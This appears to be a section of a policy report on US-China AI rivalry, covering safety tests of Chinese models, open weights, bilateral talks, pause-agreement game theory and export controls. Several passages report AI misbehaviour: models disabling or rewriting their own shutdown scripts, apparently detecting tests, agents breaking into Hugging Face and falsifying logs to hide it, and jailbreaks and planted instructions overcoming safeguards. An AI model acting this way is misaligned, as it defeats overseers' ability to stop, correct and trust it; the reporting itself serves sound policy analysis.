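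American tests found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's early models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the company's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

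The commerce secretary presented these results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", so the American government had a political use for them. But Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's own technical papers also show a jailbreaking rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models. Its testers needed about five minutes to obtain instructions for making explosives and poisons.

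Later Chinese models did better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack it. Yet it never refused to build a working attack when no malicious purpose was stated, which helps explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals from the same model. UK AISI and CAISI found that safeguards also failed to stop Moonshot's Kimi K3 from attempting a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it completed in one of ten attempts.

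In autumn 2026, several Chinese companies became more open about safety. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model with outside evaluations, and Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not change the findings. Concordia found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April one and had limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers. But Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that, without added guardrails, the model changed its own shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant tests. The assessment appeared in late November,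 more than three months after the release and too late to influence the decision to publish the weights.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 without any support from the company and found similar behaviour. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The drop suggests that the model disabled the software to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. Operators can largely prevent the problem with a single instruction, but they have to think to include it. The model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

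Chinese law does not require most of these tests. Companies have had to register public AI services before launch since 2023, but according to Qian in *China's AI Landscape*, the registry lists families of models rather than versions. A developer can therefore release a much stronger version under an old entry. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта* reports that, under rules in force since November 2025, at least 96 percent of a company's training material must count as safe, and a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions meant to provoke forbidden answers. Regulators count violence and discrimination as unsafe, but also challenges to the state's authority. A model could meet these requirements and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

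Chinese officials have begun to address other dangers. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, lists as risks models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire resources without permission. According to SemiAnalysis, the framework creates no binding duties that increase with a model's capability. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system, which could make this autumn's voluntary tests compulsory.

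### Weights that nobody can recall

Even a careful developer cannot recall a published model, and UK AISI notes that the developer can no longer watch for misuse or repair the safeguards either. Users can also alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. CAISI therefore treats its results for open models as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

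Moonshot has tried to answer this objection by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, since users can't unlock an ability that a model never learned. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without such measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction is modest, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, probably because general programming skill is most of what an attacker needs. Moonshot says it aims to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that loosens every time an American company releases a better hacking model.

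MacCarthy wants the United States to require websites and cloud companies to host only models that have passed a safety test. This would keep an untested model away from most ordinary users, but not from a criminal who already had a copy or could download one from a site abroad.

A better reply is that open models trail the closed frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with stronger models before attackers can download models of similar ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model for this purpose, and Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. But defenders have less time as the follower gets closer, and would have only one month if a second developer published its weights one month behind the leader. The reply is also much weaker for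 biology, where no quick repair exists. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models' biological abilities to reach a harmful level soon.

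## Has a close competitor brought Washington and Beijing to negotiate?

Published model weights and out-of-control AI agents can both cross borders, so the American and Chinese governments have reasons to talk about AI even while they compete over it. In 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of dangerous AI events. Both agreements followed a trade truce, and the channel also followed a series of accidents. Close competition from DeepSeek and its successors seems to have mattered less.

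### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1. They discussed the risks but signed no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute that principle, and the statement gave neither country a way to check whether the other was following it.

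Official talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the last government dialogue took place in Geneva. Xiao finds a break of more than two years remarkable when AI is advancing so fast and incidents are multiplying. DeepSeek released R1 during that break.

### The agreements of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments had not yet made the arrangement formal. MacCarthy thought a first session might take place just before a July conference in Shanghai, but in early September Xiao still considered the Geneva talks the most recent official ones.

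On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI and might meet again in two months. The United States had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though he did not explain how the system would work. The AI talks took place alongside trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

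Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's list of results. On AI, the two countries

- established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits";
- promised that the next exchange would take place by November 2026;
- agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

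Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them.

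Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and wants AI always to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

The next day, Bessent announced a military commitment that does not appear in Xinhua's account. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview, he said more narrowly that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which might still let AI act alone in a small operation.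 Either version covers more than Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear statement, but that statement at least named a specific decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the new commitment would work.

On 20 November, Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, in his Shenzhen speech, he had opposed controls on AI.

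### The missing exchange and the unfinished channel

The presidents discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, which The Korea Times took to be the exchange promised for November. But Bessent had described something more technical, in which the two sides would compare ways of testing models, and those expert talks have probably not begun. Neither Xinhua's account nor the published remarks of Bessent and Trump after the summit mention such a session. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

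The incident channel does not appear to be working yet either. Arab48 noted in September that the White House did not specify which agencies would run it or which incidents would require its use. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

Several specialists told VOA what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and employ technical staff to handle the notices. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.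 His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo's first requirement may be the hardest to meet, because a government can't warn anyone about an accident that a company has kept secret. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal included no role for private companies. The White House Accord covers monitoring and audits and would not fill this gap by itself.

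Even an existing hotline may fail in a crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) already proposed one for AI. The Lawfare article recounts that the two countries set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and a telephone link between their armed forces in 2008. Yet in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

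For this reason Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject, modelled on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. Officials who already know each other are more likely to answer the phone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University adds that the two sides don't need to trust each other before they open a channel, only to accept that both are vulnerable. A working channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not give either country's developers more time for safety work.

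### What brought the two sides together

R1's release is a poor explanation for the talks. The Geneva meeting came before it, and Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new dialogue until 16 months after it.

The trade truce fits the dates better. The United States and China raised tariffs and other barriers against each other for much of 2025. That autumn, Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States agreed to cut some tariffs, and China agreed to suspend new controls on its rare earths, metals that many industries need. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists the terms. The visits to Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen followed within about a year, and the truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Bessent said the two countries' leaders had never met in person so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants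 to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Bessent and He negotiate on both trade and AI, so a government can agree to discuss AI in order to get something else. In Shenzhen, China hoped to prevent further American limits on chips, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The truce explains why the leaders were meeting, but not why they put AI on the agenda. The accidents of summer 2026 are one obvious possible reason. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data.

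The July break-in came after the Beijing summit, so it can't explain the decision to start a dialogue. It better explains the alert channel. By September Washington was proposing an alert system, and Bessent said the risks the two sides had discussed included out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. Triolo expects one likely reason for an alert to be an agent getting into websites or other systems without permission, as happened at Hugging Face.

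Accidents of this kind would worry Beijing even if China had no strong AI developer, because an American agent could break into a Chinese hospital's computers whether or not DeepSeek existed. But a capable Chinese developer does give Washington more to ask for in return. On 20 November Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and they would have had little use for models from a developer several years behind. The presence of a close competitor has therefore probably given the two governments more to discuss, while the truce and the accidents explain most of the timing of the talks.

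### Why a close follower is hard to bargain with

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a close race makes talks and cooperation harder. According to VOA, he thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suspects the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can now achieve.

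McGuire's view seems right about limits on speed. If both countries stopped where they are, China would remain second, and a government that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept that. Beijing has already objected to measures that could keep it from catching up, according to Lim and Kok. A follower with no hope of catching up would lose less by accepting second place. If only the United States slowed down, China would gain. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from an American free-market think tank, recommends that Washington talk but refuse any enforceable limits, because other countries would use them to catch up with or overtake the United States.

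Close competition also produces disputes that strain the talks. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

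Some Chinese commentators see the American calls for a slowdown as part of the same contest. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprints an article from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in which several experts respond to Dario Amodei's September essay. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, says of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thinks the talk of runaway AI gives companies an excuse for investments that have not yet brought them an overwhelming lead.

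These experts work on telecommunications and trade rather than AI safety, and a state newspaper selected their comments. Their suspicion still has some basis, because Amodei's essay asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation as well as slow American development. To Beijing, a proposal that slows both countries and also restricts China's chips looks like a plan to make the American lead permanent. Chinese negotiators would accept a slowdown more readily without new restrictions on China, but many American supporters of a slowdown think it would be unsafe without them.

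There is a case for talking even if this problem remains unsolved. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. Two articles published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, make a similar case. Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, treat loss of control as a danger the two countries could work together to address, and describe preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing on ways of testing for it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency forces them to.

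MacCarthy's case is partly commercial, since he fears that security concerns will lead each country to ban the other's models, at a high cost to the companies that use them. He wants a neutral body to set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors to test every model against them, wherever it was made. His first step is only to share information about risks and how to assess them, without expecting agreement. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to that step. Common standards would improve safety without changing who is ahead, which makes them easier to negotiate than a limit on how fast AI is developed.

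### What an agreement on speed would need

The dialogue between Washington and Beijing has so far produced no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. Before the September meetings, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to put pacing on the agenda, but none of the published commitments mentions it.

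The AI Futures Project, the source of many of Gan's inputs, has a detailed proposal for a joint pause. Under its "Plan A", the two countries would stop advancing AI in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited centres.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines when two rival countries, a leader and a follower, would voluntarily enter and keep such a pause. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and its rival does not respond, the cheater receives 3.2 and the rival 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

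With monitoring, a country that discovers the cheating in time can resume its own development, which leaves both with 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a cheater expects 3.2 − 2.2q. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when q is about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a secret programme to deter cheating. But at that level 68 percent of attempts would still succeed, so a government that misjudged the odds or cared only about winning might try.

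Discovering a secret programme helps only if it happens before the cheater catches up. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, which is the time available to respond. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

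With less time, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of discovery, and faster inspection costs more. In the example, enough monitoring costs each country about

10.3 / w

where w is the response time in months. That is 0.86 at the start. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. The cost reaches this limit when w is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would refuse to pay for them.

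| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding to a discovery takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower does as much safety research as the leader, with inspections to confirm it | 25.5 |

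Matched safety research lengthens the pause because it makes pausing safer and so more valuable to both sides. The faster doubling of computing power shortens it, which suggests that a pause would last longer if the agreement also slowed data centre construction. Even the longest period in the table is well short of Plan A's five years.

A close second makes such an agreement harder to keep. A follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement can't begin at the main example's prices, though it can at half the price. Between complete equals, a cheater is ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. It can hold for 12.4 months if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but it can't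 hold at all if six months is enough.

Chinese developers are now about three to four months behind in general ability on public tests, closer than the follower in Gan's model. By a rough calculation from Gan's equations, a follower three months behind would catch up in about nine months if nothing else changed, and the agreement could last about eight months. In Goldstein and Salib's footrace argument, evenly matched rivals have the most reason to stop. But even if such rivals want an agreement more, they may be less able to enforce it.

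The months in these examples depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the calibrated scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to surpass human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

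An agreement can also be shorter if the danger from racing is too high or too low. Gan's wider scenario gives an international race an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a higher risk than the main example assumes. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so a cheater would have nothing to fear from discovery. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less deadly, and the agreement can hold, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 28 percent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the two countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts almost no time at the main example's monitoring cost.

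The benefit of a pause is similarly uncertain. In the wider scenario, a joint 24-month pause reduces the risk from 80 to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes development. If the second country carries on until it finishes too, the same pause reduces the risk only to 79 percent.

Politics may matter more than any of these calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story in which governments agree to restrict large training runs only after a rogue AI system attacks critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. The accidents of 2026, which were far less severe, led to a plan for a warning line.

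The existing commitments could still contribute to a later agreement. Officials who compared testing methods would have a start on matched safety research, and a government that suspected cheating could use the incident channel to demand an explanation. But each government would choose what to disclose through the channel. Finding a secret programme would require inspectors in data centres and an agreed count of chips, and neither government has committed to either.

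## Has a close competitor led to a technology cold war?

The United States and China restricted each other's access to chips, AI models and researchers while their officials planned a dialogue and an incident channel. These measures could grow into a technology cold war, a lasting separation of the two countries' technology short of armed conflict. DeepSeek can't be the only cause. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dates the current technological rivalry to 2017, six years before Liang Wenfeng founded the company.

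### American controls on chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China on 7 October 2022. Officials wanted to slow China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, later tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It extended them to less capable chips, which it now judged by how much computing power they pack into a given area rather than how fast they exchange data with other chips.

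In December 2024 BIS restricted more chipmaking equipment and blacklisted many more Chinese companies, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to American chips, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

US chip export policy has both tightened and loosened since R1. In April 2025 Trump banned exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier rules, but he later allowed them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences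 for certain chips with a case-by-case review. This made it possible to license exports of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The US government would also take 25 percent of the sales.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they couldn't buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules. The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 ends much of that freedom. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according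 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is very little for training a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The new rule could matter a great deal if governments and companies obey it. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

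Moonshot is the best-known suspected case. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. China's government disputed the allegations, and Moonshot did not respond.

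### The distillation dispute

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model. In *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, Hamit (2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable was the main source, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off for at least two of those weeks. A few weeks might still be enough to refine a nearly finished model.

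On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American companies' models, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests to American models while hiding their origin, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They advised American companies to detect such requests, share information about them and subtly alter the answers.

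The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the version of R1 that surprised investors in January 2025, though the mismatch in dates does not refute the charge.

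China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. In a translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry calls distillation common practice, says American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The claim about American companies has some support. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen in training a model, according to Global Times (2026). But Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights for others to use, while Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude.

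### Bans on models

The Pentagon's information technology agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. NASA, the Navy, the Commerce Department and several states also barred it from government devices. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but did not publish the order until October.

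ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) gives the department's reasons, including that DeepSeek stores data in China and could pass on what federal employees type. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, even though that danger does not arise when an American company runs a downloaded copy on its own servers. It does not stop private businesses and individuals from using any of these products. The order probably has little direct effect on government work. According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*, the Department of Agriculture recorded only one attempt to open DeepSeek between January and mid-2025.

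Washington has also restricted American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Two weeks later the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It later lifted the remaining limits, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

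### Chinese countermeasures

Beijing has restricted what Chinese companies buy from the United States. From about August 2025 it effectively blocked purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, although Washington had allowed them again. In January 2026 officials told technology companies not to buy Nvidia's H200 unless necessary and told customs officers not to let it in, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that officials also considered requiring every H200 buyer to buy some Chinese chips, and that they required chipmakers to get at least half the equipment for new factories from Chinese suppliers.

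Chinese chips are still much worse for training large models. In July, Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited H200 purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, *Game-changer?*, 2026). Yet in November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland (CNews, *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны*, 2026). The research firm IDC estimates that Chinese manufacturers now have 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips.

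Other measures keep people and knowledge in China. In March 2025 officials advised AI executives against visiting the United States. By May 2026 some leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the government extended this requirement to some of their spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

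On 8 July 2026, a Chinese government cybersecurity platform warned that some versions of Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identities to Anthropic. An Anthropic engineer had already acknowledged some tracking code and called it an experiment to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool from 10 July.

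On 16 October, Beijing proposed export controls on solar and biomedical technology as well as AI. By ChinaTalk's count, 14 of the 40 listed technologies would be banned from export and the other 26 would need licences. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by criminals and other non-state groups. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required for open releases and foreign licensing.

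### Which measures followed a Chinese advance?

The main chip controls would have come without DeepSeek. The United States had adopted three rounds of them before R1 appeared, and it announced the AI Diffusion Rule one week before R1's release (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). After R1, Washington did not steadily tighten the controls in response to Chinese success. It made H200 sales easier in January 2026, when Chinese models were close behind. David Sacks and others argued that such sales would discourage Chinese chipmakers.

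Rented chips were also already a concern just before R1's release, when guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discussed ByteDance's use of foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule came days after Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia's chips to China. Kratsios had tied Kimi K3 to servers in Thailand, which may have made officials more willing to act. But the rule came four months after his accusation, so the scandal better explains its timing.

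A safety problem prompted the June order to Anthropic. An American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking capabilities. MacCarthy thinks officials also worried that people in China might use such models to attack American infrastructure. That worry would apply even if China had no strong developer of its own.

The link with Chinese advances is much clearer for the measures against Chinese models, since nobody would ban or sanction models that few Americans wanted to use. Governments first blocked DeepSeek within days of R1's release. According to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the White House accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic about a week after the release of Kimi K3, which had caused American technology stocks to fall. Anthropic had been accusing Chinese companies of distillation since February,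 but the White House took up the complaint when a Chinese model came close to the best American ones.

Beijing's limits on staff and exports also depend on China's technological success, since a government has little reason to guard weak technology. The Straits Times quotes Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant, as saying that the October list concentrates on industries "where China holds a growing edge". The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed keeping China's best models at home partly because Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed them. The push for home-made chips came instead from American controls, which had shown Chinese companies how easily they could lose their suppliers.

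Each side took some measures in response to the other's. Anthropic added tracking code to Claude Code to stop distillation, the Chinese authorities treated the code as a backdoor, and Alibaba banned the tool. Each step was defensible on its own, but together they reduced the number of Chinese engineers working openly with an American model.

A strong second developer therefore did not start the separation, but it probably helped to extend it from chips to models and researchers.

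### How separation could raise race risk

Separation first affects what each side knows about the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that fear a moderate danger can hold each other to a slower pace only if each soon learns when the other speeds up. Researchers spread news of unreleased work when they travel, meet and change jobs, and China's travel rules reduce such contact. If Beijing also stopped companies from publishing model weights, American and British institutes could no longer test Chinese models on their own servers. The American advice to alter answers could also mislead a Chinese safety researcher who reaches Claude through a proxy and does not know the results are false.

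Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take fewer risks when they don't know each other's position, provided that even a tiny lead decides the race. But governments usually make assumptions about what they can't see. Secrecy makes them hurry if they assume that a hidden rival is ahead, as the US Air Force did in the missile race of the 1950s.

Separation also removes each side's stake in the other's success. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. If Nvidia had filled all the orders, the sales would have brought in about $54 billion, of which the American government would have received $13.5 billion. A country that earns this much from its rival's progress loses less when the rival does well, which lowers enmity in Armstrong's model. With a lead of 0.3, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the leader's safety level from 60 to 40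 percent. It is uncertain how much trade affects a government's enmity, because export revenue may do little to reassure a government that fears military defeat.

Finally, each side builds to its own standards, which makes a later agreement harder to check. Inspectors counting China's chips today could start from Nvidia's sales records, at least for chips sold legally. If Chinese laboratories trained only on Huawei's chips, inspectors would depend on Chinese records, and any monitoring device designed for Nvidia's chips would need a Chinese equivalent that both governments trusted. Separate safety tests cause a similar problem because neither government has much reason to accept a certificate based on tests it did not help design.

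The Cairo Review essay, published in 2025, predicted that American controls would prevent any international system for AI safety. That prediction was too strong, since the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in 2026 while most of the controls remained in place.

### The case that controls lower the stakes

Supporters of controls reply that a weaker follower makes the race less dangerous. A developer with fewer chips can't run as many experiments or train models as large. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become "a closer competitor" if it had unlimited computing power. Supporters argue that if a follower falls too far behind to have a realistic chance of winning, the leader can spend time on safety without fear of being overtaken.

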